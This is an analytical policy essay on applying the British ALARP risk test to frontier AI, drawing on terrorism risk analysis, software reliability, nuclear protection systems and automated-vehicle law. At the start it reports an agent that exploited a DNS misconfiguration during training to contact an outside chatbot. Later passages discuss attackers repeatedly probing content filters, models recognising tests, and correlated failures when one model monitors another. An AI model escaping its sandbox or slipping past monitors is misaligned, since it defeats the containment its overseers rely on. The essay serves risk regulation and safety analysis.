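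The pause of September 2026 shows how an unexpected event can trigger a new judgment. On 20 September, during a training task that involved searching for information, an agent exploited a configuration error in the system that translates internet names into addresses to send a question to an outside chatbot. Nihon Jiji Shimbun reports that monitoring software detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but that the work was not stopped for another two and a half hours.

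OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. It investigated the cause and added blocks in two independent layers. In effect, the company treated the lack of internet access as part of its design basis and stopped work when that condition failed.

OpenAI has since made it faster to stop its models. If monitors detect that a research model has reached the internet, the system pauses the work automatically. A separate control system can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction. Most of the delay in September came after a person had started looking at the problem, and these measures address that part. They depend on the monitors detecting a breach, and EconoTimes notes that OpenAI does not claim its isolated environments are impossible to escape.

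### Whether reassessment can keep pace

Defenders of ALARP can point out that the law never treated an assessment as permanent. ONR describes the duty as ongoing and says that changes in circumstances can alter both the risk and whether the safeguards are adequate. Good practice also changes as people learn more about hazards and invent better controls. What is "reasonably practicable" can become stricter as soon as a better safeguard is available, whereas a fixed technical rule may stay out of date until someone rewrites it.

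New knowledge can require a new judgment even if nothing else has changed. In August 2026, OpenAI thought its Astra model might reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, the highest in its framework. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, concluded after further tests that the model met that level and needed stronger safeguards. Under a continuing duty, a developer that learned this after release could not rely on its earlier, more favourable assessment, although adding safeguards at that point might cost more.

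Some older rules would need adjusting for short-lived products. ONR may accept that an improvement is not worth making if a plant has an irrevocable closing date, typically within ten years. It also expects the plant's remaining life to be short compared with its design life. Almost any AI model will be obsolete within ten years, so a developer could use the first condition alone to refuse nearly every improvement. A model meant for one year of use, with ten months left, would fail the second condition.

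Review intervals could be scaled in the same way. Ten years between reviews is a quarter of a 40-year reactor's life, which is equivalent to three months for a model in use for one year. METR took nearly four months to publish one of its reviews of Anthropic, so outside assessors working at that speed would not finish one review before the next was due.

Developers could save time by rechecking only the parts of the safety argument that a change affects. This would work if they had recorded what each claim depended on, but a small amount of retraining can affect many of a model's abilities at once. They can also use AI to run more of the tests, which should speed up assessment as models improve. People would still have to decide whether the results justified carrying on.

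If assessment can't keep up, the developer can slow down the changes. Waiting is a safety measure, so the ALARP test applies to it. Suppose a developer wants to release an update immediately, but a review would take eight weeks. There is a 10% chance that the update would raise p from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 for the year it is in use, which adds 0.9 deaths on average. Suppose also that the review would reliably find the problem and the developer would fix it. With the same value per death and disproportion factor as before, the developer must wait unless waiting would lose it more than £18 million.

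If an eight-week review would cost £30 million in delay, the test would let the developer release the update without it. An equally reliable four-week review might cost only £15 million in delay, and the developer would then have to wait for it. Faster assessments would therefore be harder for developers to justify skipping.

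## Adversaries who adapt to safeguards

An ALARP judgment can go out of date by accident, as when a developer retrains its model, but an attacker tries to undermine it deliberately. Strengthening one pipe doesn't make the corroded pipe beside it more likely to burst, but a person who wants to cause harm can study the safeguards, look for the weakest point and wait for a good moment.

Precautions against accidents can help an attacker. In its statutory guidance on protecting public places from terrorism, the Home Office (2026) describes a church whose fire plan sends everyone to an assembly point outside. In an attack, the waiting crowd could become a second target, so under the church's attack plan, people scatter in several directions.

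### Why past attacks are a poor guide

Engineers developed probabilistic risk assessment for systems such as nuclear reactors. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Department of Homeland Security applied it to terrorism, using a simple formula:

risk = chance of an attack × chance that it succeeds × harm if it does

Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence"*, objected that the formula ignores correlations between its terms. These correlations are likely because attackers prefer targets where they expect to succeed. Cox also argued that ranking targets by their scores does not show how best to divide a budget among them.

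Ezell and colleagues defended the approach in 2010, arguing that judging the probability of an attack is not fundamentally different from judging that of an earthquake or a mechanical failure. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, replied with hypothetical examples in which the difference matters. In one example, a defender has good records of two types of attack but can strengthen its defences against only one of them.

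| Who attacked | Type A attacks that succeeded | Type B attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Elite attackers | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary attackers | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| Everyone | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

Type B works nearly twice as often as type A for both groups of attackers. But the defender has only the bottom row, where type A looks four times as likely to succeed. That is only because the elite attackers have mostly chosen it. If the defender strengthens its defences against type A, the elite attackers will switch to type B and succeed more often than before.

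An attacker may also react to the risk assessment itself. Suppose experts publish a ranking of five possible attacks by likelihood. An attacker who reads it avoids the top two because the defender will have prepared for them, avoids the bottom two because they probably won't work, and carries out the third. Publishing the ranking has made it wrong, even if the experts ranked the attacks carefully.

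Keeping the assessment secret does not fully solve the problem, because the attacker can still learn things that the defender doesn't know. Brown and Cox imagine an attacker choosing between two cities. An attack would have a 30% chance of success in city A and a 60% chance in city B, and a successful attack on either would kill a million people. The defender can protect one city heavily, which would cut the deaths there to 100,000, or both lightly, which would cut the deaths in either to 200,000.

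Whether to spend the money on City B alone or on both cities depends on what the attacker can discover beforehand, which the formula leaves out. If the attacker can find out whether an attack on B would work, and will switch to A if it wouldn't, protecting B alone saves 540,000 lives on average, while protecting both saves 576,000. If the attacker can't learn anything useful beforehand, protecting B alone is better.

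Brown and Cox recommend listing the attack probabilities consistent with what the defender knows, then choosing the defence with the smallest expected loss under the worst of them. This is more cautious than relying on a single best estimate, but someone still has to decide which probabilities to list.

### The defence of probabilistic assessment

Ezell answered that intelligence analysts already consider what terrorists know, and that toy examples do not show that the proposed alternatives would work on real problems. In *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* (2011), Brown and Cox replied that analysts cannot account for knowledge they lack, and that one counterexample can disprove a general claim.

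They are right about the general claim, but their examples don't show how often the formula leads to bad decisions in practice. Ezell's question about scale is also fair, because an analyst can work out an attacker's best response much more easily for two cities than for thousands of bridges and substations.

Ezell also cited a US military system for forecasting crises, which had a target of 80% accuracy. Brown and Cox quoted an evaluation of the system, which found that simple models could come close to this target by assuming that whatever was happening would continue. Such models miss the start of every new conflict. A yearly forecast that nobody will use AI to cause a catastrophe would probably also have an excellent record, but it would miss the first catastrophe.

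The National Academies' *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) found the three-part framework "philosophically suitable" for breaking risk into components, but warned that misusing the tools of risk analysis could sometimes invalidate the results. The three terms are a useful checklist even if analysts don't multiply them.

Cox instead prefers a two-level model. The defender predicts the attacker's best response to each possible set of safeguards, then chooses the set that leaves the attacker with the worst options. An ALARP assessor could do the same.

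### A worked example with two routes

Suppose an attacker wants to release toxic gas from a storage site and could enter through the main gate or the loading bay, each with an 80% chance of success. Securing only one leaves the chance at 80%, because the attacker uses the other, while securing both reduces it to 10%.

Suppose also that each year there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that someone will attempt the attack, and that a successful attack would kill 1,000 people. Securing both routes would then avert an average of 0.7 deaths a year. At £2 million per death averted and a disproportion factor of 10, the site must spend up to £14 million a year on securing them. All these figures are invented.

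| What the site assesses | Yearly cost | Attacker's chance afterwards | Most the site must spend | Required? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main gate alone | £4 million | 80% | £0 | No |
| Loading bay alone | £9 million | 80% | £0 | No |
| Both together | £13 million | 10% | £14 million | Yes |
| Loading bay, once the gate is secure | £9 million | 10% | £14 million | Yes |

If a site's operators consider each route separately, they can correctly report that neither safeguard alone would have saved anyone, reject both, and leave both routes unprotected.

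An analyst who relies on past attacks would make a different mistake. If earlier attackers used the two routes equally often, securing the gate would seem to reduce the average chance of a successful attack to 45%. The analyst would value this at up to £7 million a year and require it. Securing the loading bay would seem to be worth the same amount, but it costs £9 million, so the analyst would reject it. The site would then spend £4 million a year on securing the gate, and attackers would enter through the loading bay instead.

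Some attackers don't adapt. If one in five would try only their first choice of route, securing the gate alone would reduce the chance of a successful attack to 73%. Under ALARP, the site would then have to spend up to £1.4 million on securing the gate, which would cover a cheap lock but not the £4 million gate.

Assessors should therefore group safeguards that block alternative routes to the same harm, and measure their combined benefit by how much worse they make the attacker's best remaining route. British practice allows this because HSE already expects duty holders to consider combinations of measures.

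Grouping safeguards can also hide a useless one in a good package. Suppose the site adds a £500,000 fence across a third route that offered only a 5% chance of success. The package now costs £13.5 million and still passes, although the fence achieves nothing. The assessor can find useless safeguards by removing one at a time and checking whether the attacker's best option improves. Removing the gate or the loading bay protection would return the attacker's chance of success to 80%, so both stay, while removing the fence would leave it unchanged.

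This becomes laborious as the list of safeguards grows. Ten possible safeguards can form 1,023 packages, and the assessor has to predict the attacker's response to each. In practice, the assessor would probably work through the routes in order, starting with the easiest to attack.

### Reasonable practicability in the 2025 terrorism law

Parliament recently applied the "reasonably practicable" standard to protection against deliberate attacks in the *Terrorism (Protection of Premises) Act 2025*, also known as Martyn's Law. The Act followed the inquiry into the 2017 Manchester Arena bombing, which killed 22 people. According to its explanatory notes, there was previously no legal obligation to consider the risk of a terrorist attack across the range of places the Act covers.

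Section 5 requires whoever controls the premises to ensure, "so far as is reasonably practicable", that they have appropriate procedures for reducing physical harm if an attack occurs there or nearby. The four kinds are evacuating people, moving them somewhere safer inside, locking the premises down, and telling people what is happening. Section 6 also requires larger premises to reduce their vulnerability to an attack.

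| Duty | 200 to 799 people | 800 or more people |
|---|---|---|
| Procedures for responding to an attack | Yes | Yes |
| Measures covering monitoring, movement, physical security and sensitive information | No | Yes |
| Written assessment sent to the Security Industry Authority | No | Yes |

The numbers are for people who may reasonably be expected to be present at the same time. The stricter duty also applies to events for 800 or more people that check tickets, payment or membership. Places of worship face only the lighter duty, whatever their size.

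The Home Office explains that the Act assumes an attack might occur anywhere, so it does not take into account how likely one is at a particular place. The law firm Lewis Silkin observes in *Martyn's Law* (2026) that most risk regulation multiplies probability by impact, whereas the Act leaves out probability.

HSE's precautionary procedure makes a similar assumption but, unlike the Act, sets no sensible limit on spending. The explanatory notes describe the Act's lists of procedures and categories of measures as exhaustive, and its thresholds excuse smaller venues from the more expensive duties. Parliament has in effect decided in advance how much to ask of each size of venue, so the people running a village hall don't have to estimate its chance of being attacked.

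The Home Office also interprets "reasonably practicable" more leniently than the nuclear regulator, ONR, does. It says the phrase means "proportionate", does not mention gross disproportion, and lets venues consider what they can afford, which ONR does not allow. In one Home Office example, a rugby club's entrance queue is exposed to a vehicle attack, but the club would need a substantial loan to install protective bollards. It instead moves the queue to a rear entrance, where a single removable bollard can block the road.

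The guidance does treat safeguards as a package. It points out that searching bags at the main entrance achieves little if people can get in unsearched through another entrance, and it tells larger venues to plan their measures as a whole system. It also says that a safeguard can create a new target. In one example, the organiser of an antiques market searches visitors at random because searching everyone would create a long queue outside.

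These duties are not yet in force, so there is no evidence of how well they work. Lewis Silkin expects them to begin no earlier than April 2027. They also concern people at physical premises and do not require an AI developer to stop terrorists from using its model.

Other British safety law may cover the risk from some attackers. HSE says that employers who use AI must reduce the risk to health and safety so far as is reasonably practicable, and that this should include addressing cyber security threats. An employer whose AI system controls a crane would therefore have to consider the risk of hacking as well as software faults.

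### Security plans and security cases

Nuclear regulation treats safety and security separately. ONR judges safety against the ALARP duty, but operators also need an approved security plan under regulations made in 2003. They plan their security against a design basis threat, an official description of the attackers they must be able to defeat. It may cover the number of attackers, their weapons and whether they have help from insiders.

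A design basis threat is an official description of the attackers that an operator's security must be able to stop, much as a design basis flood is the water level that its safety measures must withstand. The operator does not have to estimate how likely such an attack is. It can test its defences with exercises in which a team plays the attackers and looks for an undefended route.

Safety cases don't transfer easily to security either. Alexander, Hawkins and Kelly (2017), quoted by Feakins and colleagues, found that moving from safety cases to security cases involves "practical challenges". Feakins and colleagues add that the two kinds of case have historically been separate, despite attempts to integrate them, and that the idea of a "national security safety case" for AI would surprise safety engineers.

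Publishing a safety case lets outsiders challenge it more effectively, but a security case that lists its own weaknesses also helps attackers. The 2025 Act requires venues to send their written assessments to a regulator, and it restricts the disclosure of plans of licensed premises that could help a terrorist. An AI developer could similarly show its detailed security case to a regulator and trusted reviewers and publish only the conclusions, though the public would then have to rely on those reviewers.

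Some disclosure can improve security. Brown and Cox point out that credible information about countermeasures may persuade attackers that an attempt isn't worthwhile. Announcing that a site has strong defences may deter attackers, but details of where those defences stop would help them.

### Misuse of AI models

People who want to misuse an AI model can also adapt to its safeguards. If one model refuses a request, they can try again or switch to another developer's model. They might also be able to use an open model, which anyone can download and run.

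A filter's test result can overstate how well it stops a persistent attacker. If a filter blocks 95% of dangerous requests, an attacker who makes 20 independent attempts still has a 64% chance of getting at least one past it. A developer could suspend any customer after three blocked requests and check customers' identities so that nobody who was suspended could return under another name. Either measure would achieve little alone, but if both worked perfectly, the attacker would get only three attempts, and the chance of success would fall to 14%.

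| Safeguards added to the filter | Attacker's chance of success |
|---|---|
| None | 64% |
| Suspension alone | 64% |
| Identity checks alone | 64% |
| Both | 14% |

A developer that assessed suspension and identity checks separately would reject both, as the storage site did with its gate and loading bay. The example also shows why a developer should test its filter with people who keep trying and learn from each failure. A fixed list of dangerous requests measures only how well the filter handles those requests, and attackers can try others. Some models also recognise when they are being tested, which similarly weakens test evidence.

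The problem is harder when the alternative routes belong to different companies. Suppose two developers each offer a model that would give an attacker an 80% chance of success, and that the chance would fall to 10% if both added safeguards. Each company can correctly say that its own safeguard would save nobody, because attackers would use the other model. Under ALARP, neither company has to add its safeguard, even if the two safeguards together would easily pass the test.

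Section 8 of the 2025 Act deals with a similar problem in shopping centres. The people responsible for a qualifying shop and for the centre around it must coordinate so far as is reasonably practicable. Their evacuation plans could otherwise send everyone to the same exit. Frontier developers have no equivalent duty to coordinate their safeguards.

A regulator could instead assess both developers' safeguards as one package and recognise them as relevant good practice. Each company would then have to adopt its part, whether or not that part was worthwhile alone. This would work less well for open models, because anyone who has downloaded one can keep using it and may be able to remove its safeguards. If attackers already have an equally useful open model, restricting the two commercial ones may achieve little.

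### Whether security needs its own standard

Supporters of a separate standard for security can point to the nuclear industry's use of a specified threat, which gives the developer something definite to defend against and prevents it from dismissing an attack as too unlikely. Brown and Cox report that the US military plans for infrastructure attacks in a similar way, by considering the worst an adversary is capable of instead of guessing which attack it will choose.

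But someone still has to decide how strong an attacker to specify, and that depends partly on how likely such an attacker is. No company could defend a model against every intelligence agency in the world acting together. And as with a capability threshold, a developer that meets the specification has no reason to add further safeguards, even cheap ones.

Defenders of ALARP can reply that the two-route problem comes from assessing safeguards one at a time, which the test does not require. If the storage site's operator assesses the gate and the loading bay together, the ordinary formula gives a sensible answer. The formula also limits spending, which a specified threat alone does not.

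That reply solves the grouping problem but leaves the uncertainty about how often people will attack. If the yearly chance of an attack is 1 in 1,000, the storage site must spend up to £14 million, so it has to buy the £13 million package. At 1 in 1,100, the limit falls to £12.7 million and the site can refuse the package. No intelligence agency could estimate the chance of an attack precisely enough to tell these two cases apart. The safeguards may also lower that chance by deterring some attackers, or divert them to a neighbouring site that the assessment doesn't cover.

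The two approaches work better together. A regulator could specify an attacker's skill, money, time and access to other models, and require developers to defeat that attacker with whatever safeguards they choose. It would then use ALARP to decide which further safeguards they must add, so a developer that met the specification would still have to adopt any cheap improvement. The specification would need frequent revision, because better models make attackers more capable.

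## What happened when ALARP was applied to software and autonomous systems

A frontier AI model is a kind of software, and British regulators were applying ALARP to software by the late 1980s. They seldom had a reliable figure for how often a program would fail, so their experience shows how the test works without one. The nuclear industry dealt with this mainly by limiting how far a plant's safety could depend on any program. That is harder to do for a self-driving car, and harder still for a general-purpose AI model.

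### Why software fails differently

Pumps wear out, so an engineer can run a thousand of them, count the failures and estimate how many accidents a better pump would prevent. Software does not wear out, and Butler and Finelli (1991) point out in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that its faults are present from the start. A fault has no effect until an input triggers it, and the program will then fail on that input every time until someone corrects the fault. Engineers call this systematic failure.

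These failures still look random to an observer, because nobody knows which inputs will arrive next or which of them will trigger a fault. Writing for a study group that advised on nuclear safety, Littlewood, Bainbridge and Bloomfield (1998) therefore concluded in *The use of computers in safety-critical applications* that probabilities apply to software as much as to hardware. However, those probabilities are difficult to determine.

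Engineers can build a margin into most physical structures. A bridge that holds 80 tonnes, for example, will also hold 40. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain that software lacks this continuity. A program might handle the values 1,000 and 1,002 correctly and fail on 1,001. Its failures come from unusual combinations of events, so engineers can't add a margin the way they would by using thicker steel. Spare copies also help less than they do with equipment such as pumps, which seldom break at the same moment, because computers running the same program will all fail on the same input.

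Littlewood and Strigini cite a study of large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. Correcting one of these faults hardly improves the program and may introduce a worse one.

Software undermines the central comparison in ALARP because the value of another code review depends on which faults it would find, and nobody knows that beforehand. Littlewood and colleagues called the application of ALARP to software "problematic", though they accepted that obvious cases still need no calculation.

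### What a clean test record proves

Suppose a program has passed n tests without failing, and the tests were a fair sample of the inputs it will meet in use. If its true chance of failing on each input is p, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which a clean run that long would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

After 1,000 tests without a failure, p could therefore still be as high as 3 in 1,000. For 99% confidence, the bound is 4.6/n. A single failure would raise the 95% bound to about 4.7/n.

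The last column below assumes that each test takes five minutes, about the average for the reactor protection software at Sizewell B.

| Claimed chance of failure per demand | Clean tests needed for 95% confidence | Clean tests needed for 99% confidence | Time for the 99% tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,600 | 16 days |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 46,000 | 160 days |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 4.6 million | 44 years |
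| 1 in 1 billion | 3 billion | 4.6 billion | 44,000 years |

Some industries set targets near the bottom of this table, including civil aviation, with its limit of one in a billion per flight-hour. That limit is less extreme than it sounds because, according to Littlewood and Strigini, a system that just met it would still have about a 10% chance of causing at least one catastrophic failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years.

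Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to test a system with a 1 in a billion chance of failing during a 10-hour mission. One copy would run for more than 1.1 million years on average before failing. Testing 10,000 copies at once would reduce the wait to 114 years.

Evidence about how a company built its software is not enough to show that the software meets a target of 1 in a billion. Suppose a development method has produced a sufficiently reliable program in all ten of its previous projects. On Littlewood and Strigini's formula, someone who started with no opinion about the method should put its chance of succeeding again at 11 in 12. That is encouraging, but it is far less confidence than the target implies.

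These limits concern what a company can show before a system enters service. Littlewood and colleagues note that software has run for years on hundreds of aircraft without failing. But the regulator has to decide whether to allow the first flight.

The same arithmetic applies to self-driving cars. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), a study for the research organisation RAND, started from the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by that rate gives about 275 million miles, the distance the cars would have to drive without a death to show with 95% confidence that they were no more deadly than human drivers. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years. A company could collect the miles faster by selling the cars first, but it would then be testing them on the public.

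Faster computers have since made long simulated tests much cheaper. In their retrospective *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) say that other doubts then become more important, such as whether the simulator and the program that marks the results can be trusted. They also deny having set a universal limit on how much a company can show, which depends on the system and the evidence available.

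### Rigour in place of measured risk

Standards bodies specified how carefully companies should build software because companies could not measure its risk closely enough. IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, defines four safety integrity levels. An analyst determines the level from how much protection the system has to provide, and the level determines which techniques developers should use to specify, write and check the software.

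| Integrity level | Chance of failing when needed | Clean tests to confirm the upper limit, at 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | About 30 |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | About 300 |
| 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | About 3,000 |
| 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | About 30,000 |

The Ministry of Defence's 1997 software standard, Defence Standard 00-55, also required more rigorous methods for more critical software. From 2004, the Ministry moved away from prescribing methods and asked contractors for a safety case with direct evidence about the system they were delivering.

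Critics object that nobody knows how much the prescribed methods improve safety. Littlewood and colleagues said that relaxing the development process for less critical software generally has an unpredictable effect on its reliability. Thirteen years later, Littlewood and Strigini found it "astonishing" that the users of IEC 61508 still did not agree on what they could claim about a system built to a given level. They blamed the industry for failing to collect evidence, such as how often a property that engineers had "proved" of a program later turned out to be false.

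The levels are defensible because it makes sense to look harder for faults in the programs that could do the most damage, even if nobody can say how many deaths this prevents. They also provide a benchmark for ALARP, because a recognised standard can serve as relevant good practice.

Relying on standards kept ALARP usable for software, but it changed what an ALARP verdict meant. A regulator can usually check that good practice has kept pipeline accidents rare, whereas a company may follow every recommendation in the standard for critical software without anyone knowing whether the remaining risk is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100,000.

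### The Sizewell B protection software

Sizewell B, a nuclear power station on the Suffolk coast, was the main British test of these ideas. It has two systems for shutting down the reactor in an emergency. The primary system runs identical software in four channels, while the secondary is hard-wired and does not use computers. In Hansard (1989), the record of Parliament, a minister explained that the primary system would protect against all faults and the secondary only against the more likely ones.

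The safety case required the primary system to fail no more than once in 1,000 demands and the secondary system no more than once in 10,000. If the two fail independently, they will fail together no more than once in 10 million demands. The station could meet a strict overall target while requiring fairly modest reliability from the software.

The software was still controversial. The Independent reported an open letter in which the British Computer Society called the software too long and complex to be completely reliable. According to Hansard (1993), the nuclear inspectorate replied that it was already dealing with any safety issues the letter raised.

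Independent assessors put in about as much work as the supplier had. They examined how the supplier had developed the software, analysed the finished code and tested it. They and the regulator agreed that it met the target of 1 in 1,000. Other experts wanted further tests that simulated emergencies in the proportions expected in real life. About 4,600 such tests without a failure would have supported the same figure with 99% confidence.

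Littlewood and colleagues found no objective principle for settling this dispute. Unless the extra tests revealed a fault, they would only have increased confidence in a figure the assessors already accepted. ALARP, as then understood, governed what the operator had to do to make the system dependable, but not how much evidence the operator had to produce.

An invented example shows why the hard-wired backup mattered to the ALARP calculation. Suppose a plant needs an emergency shutdown once a year for 40 years, and 100 people die if the shutdown fails. The software has a chance q of failing each time, and a £10 million analysis would halve q. If each death averted is valued at the usual £2 million and the disproportion factor is 10, the operator must spend up to £40 billion × q on the analysis when the software is the only protection. A backup that covers the same faults and fails independently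 once in 10,000 times reduces that limit to £4 million × q.

| Estimate of q | Most the operator must spend, software alone | Most the operator must spend, with the backup |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | £4 billion | £400,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | £40 million | £4,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | £4 million | £400 |

Without the backup, the decision on the £10 million analysis changes between the last two rows, and experts could argue about q for years. With the backup, the operator can decline the analysis in every row, so it no longer needs to know q precisely. It must still follow good practice in writing the software.

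Later guidance built on this approach. ONR's *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023) treats 1 in 10,000 as the lowest failure probability that anyone can justify for a single computer-based safety system. Without a sufficiently robust justification, the operator may claim only about 3 in 10. If the most important safety functions need several different systems and one uses computers, ONR expects another not to use them.

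The operator must show ONR that the supplier worked to a high standard throughout, and independent experts must then examine the finished system thoroughly. If they find many faults, ONR questions the whole production process as well as the individual errors. ONR also expects the operator to justify its confidence in the system and explain why further measures are not reasonably practicable. This partly fills the gap that the Sizewell B dispute exposed, because the operator now has to defend its decision not to do more.

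Software risk remains hard to quantify. Research published by ONR found that analysts lacked guidance on producing best estimates of software reliability, so software failures artificially dominated the results of some plant risk models. If analysts use a cautious figure for software and best estimates for everything else, improvements to the software will look more valuable than they are. An operator could then spend money on software when spending it elsewhere in the plant would have saved more lives.

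Targets have also become stricter. Littlewood and Strigini report that the protection system of the UK EPR, a later reactor design, had to fail no more than once in a billion demands, a hundred times less often than the one at Sizewell B.

### Machine learning and the York methods

The 1998 study group advised against using neural networks, the technology behind today's AI models, in systems that need high integrity. It said that the networks can behave unpredictably and that their recommendations are hard for engineers to validate.

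Engineers have put neural networks into cars and medical devices, and researchers at the University of York have developed methods for arguing that they are safe. Developers can check conventional software against a written specification, but a network that recognises pedestrians learns from examples, and nobody can write down exactly what a pedestrian looks like. York's method for machine learning, AMLAS, therefore requires developers to justify the training and test data as well as the model. If the car will drive at night, for instance, the developer must show that the data contain enough pedestrians in the dark.

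*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) combines this with York's other methods. BIG stands for "balanced, integrated and grounded". The argument has four main parts, shown here for an invented hospital product that recommends sepsis treatment and uses a chatbot to explain its advice.

| Part of the argument | What the developer might have to show |
|---|---|
| Ethics | Patients and doctors have good reason to accept the trade-offs, for example between safety and privacy |
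| The whole system | Doctors have time to check a recommendation and can reject it |
| A model built for one purpose | The treatment model learned from patients like those in this hospital |
| A general-purpose model | The chatbot does not invent medical facts when it explains the advice |

Habli and colleagues describe a treatment model that might recommend a drug that raises blood pressure to a patient whose blood pressure is already high. Doctors identify that danger, and the developers then penalise the model for such recommendations during training.

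ALARP usually weighs safety against money, time and trouble. In the ethical part, Habli and colleagues also want risk reduction to be proportionate, but they count losses of fairness and personal autonomy as well. A hospital could perhaps make its product safer by recording everything patients say. An assessor who counted only money would require this because it would cost little.

The BIG argument is a way of organising evidence, and it is too new to have an accident record. Habli and colleagues acknowledge Leveson's point about the lack of evidence for safety cases and say that industries have adopted them because they seem sensible.

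### Two standards for automated vehicles

Australia and Great Britain have chosen different legal standards for self-driving vehicles. Australia's National Transport Commission, which advises governments on transport law, proposed a duty close to ALARP. The company responsible for an automated driving system would have to ensure that the system operates safely, so far as is reasonably practicable. The Commission wanted a general duty because it would cover dangers that nobody foresaw when writing the rules. Australian companies also know this kind of duty from other transport safety laws. The duty is still a proposal. Governments first hoped to have the framework in place by 2026 and later moved the target to 2027.

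Great Britain invented the ALARP test but chose a human benchmark for automated vehicles. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, ministers must write safety principles that aim to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers and to make the roads safer overall. The Law Commissions, which reviewed the subject for the government, had concluded that deciding how safe is safe enough was a political choice. The government argued that the public already expects care and competence from human drivers. It preferred this standard to the average driver's because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or distracted.

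The British standard is not yet fully in operation. In 2025 the government said it would allow pilots of self-driving passenger services from spring 2026 and aimed to implement the whole Act in the second half of 2027.

ALARP and the human-driver benchmark can lead to different decisions. Suppose a car model matches a careful and competent driver and kills one person every 200 million miles, and each car lasts for 150,000 miles. A £500 sensor would prevent a fifth of those deaths, which is 0.00015 deaths over one car's life, valued at £300. With a disproportion factor of 3, ALARP requires the manufacturer to spend up to £900 per car to prevent them, so it must fit the sensor. If the human benchmark were the only requirement, the manufacturer could leave the sensor out, because the car already meets that standard.

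If a car is still more dangerous than a careful driver after its maker has adopted every reasonably practicable measure, the benchmark would keep it off the road, whereas the duty alone might allow it. Australia also plans to approve systems before they go on sale, so the duty would not be the only check.

With a human benchmark, the regulator does not have to value a life or choose a disproportion factor, but still needs evidence. Accident statistics cover all drivers, including bad ones, so someone has to estimate how often careful and competent drivers kill people. If their rate is half the American average, the 275 million miles needed as evidence become 550 million.

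### What carries over to frontier AI

The limits on testing software also apply to AI models. Suppose a model refuses all 10,000 dangerous requests in a test. Its developer can then be 95% confident that the model answers fewer than 3 in 10,000 such requests. If people send a million similar requests a year, it could still answer 300 of them. Developers can run AI tests quickly and in parallel, so they may be able to run millions. The larger doubts are whether the responses are marked correctly and whether the test requests resemble real ones, as Littlewood and Strigini found with simulators. The test won't be representative of requests from an attacker who adapts them to get past the model's refusals.

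Frontier models fail somewhat differently from older software. Developers usually build some randomness into a model's choice of words, so it may refuse a request once and answer it the next time. But every copy has the same weakness, so running more copies adds little protection.

The problem of shared weaknesses also arises when one AI model monitors another. Butler and Finelli considered three separately written programs that vote on each output once a second and are each wrong once in a million times. If their errors are independent, the chance of the group failing in an hour is about 1 in 100 million. If they are not, it could be as high as about 1 in 100. Littlewood and colleagues suggest assuming that a second, different program makes a system only about ten times as reliable. On that rule, a model and a monitor that each fail once in 1,000 times would fail together once in 10,000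 times, rather than the once in a million expected if their failures were independent. Two AI models trained on much of the same text may do no better.

The criticism of integrity levels also applies to AI developers' capability thresholds, which prescribe safeguards by level too. Unless developers record how well those safeguards work in practice, they could still disagree in 20 years about what each level achieves.

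A regulator could borrow ONR's limits on reliability claims. For example, it might refuse to accept without statistical evidence that any single AI safeguard fails less than one time in 1,000. Developers would then have to add other kinds of protection instead of producing more optimistic estimates for one safeguard.

Backup protection is harder to carry over to AI from other industries. If an AI system controls a chemical plant, engineers can fit a mechanical relief valve that works whatever the AI does. If a model gives someone instructions for making a pathogen, the remaining protection may be a company that screens DNA orders, which the model's developer does not control. Operators can also put a reactor into a safe state by shutting it down, but shutting down a model does not take back instructions that someone has already copied.

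The human benchmark suits some uses of AI better than others. A regulator could compare an AI that reads X-rays with a careful and competent radiologist. No human professional answers questions from millions of strangers on every subject, so the regulator has no obvious person to compare a general-purpose model with.

The systems differ most in their operating settings. Littlewood and colleagues could say that engineers understood the full set of emergencies a reactor protection system might face and how often each would occur, which made 4,600 simulated emergencies a fair sample. A self-driving car meets far more varied conditions, but its maker can restrict it to certain roads, speeds and weather, and the British Act ties authorisation to particular locations and circumstances. A general-purpose model has no such restrictions. Even for ordinary software, Littlewood and Strigini said that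 nobody could use test results from one environment to predict reliability in another.

Habli and colleagues respond that a general-purpose model does not cause harm on its own, and that a safety case has to consider who is using it, for what and with which resources. This works well for the hospital product because its maker can describe the patients and staff and test for the situations they are likely to meet.

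The hospital's supplier did not build the chatbot in that product, however. It is like a nuclear operator that buys ready-made software, and Littlewood and colleagues warned that such a buyer may find it extremely difficult or impossible to show afterwards that the software is good enough. The supplier would need the model developer's training and testing records, and a promise to keep the assessed version available. If the developer would provide neither, the supplier would have to limit the chatbot, for example by letting it choose only from explanations that doctors had already approved.

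## The case for flexible duties on novel technology

People keep finding new uses for frontier models, so nobody can list in advance every situation that a safety rule would have to cover. Defenders of ALARP see this as a reason to prefer the test, because rules written for today's models may not fit the next ones, while a duty to do whatever is reasonably practicable would still apply. Britain accepted this reasoning for workplaces in general half a century ago, after more than a century of detailed rules.

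### What Robens found and proposed

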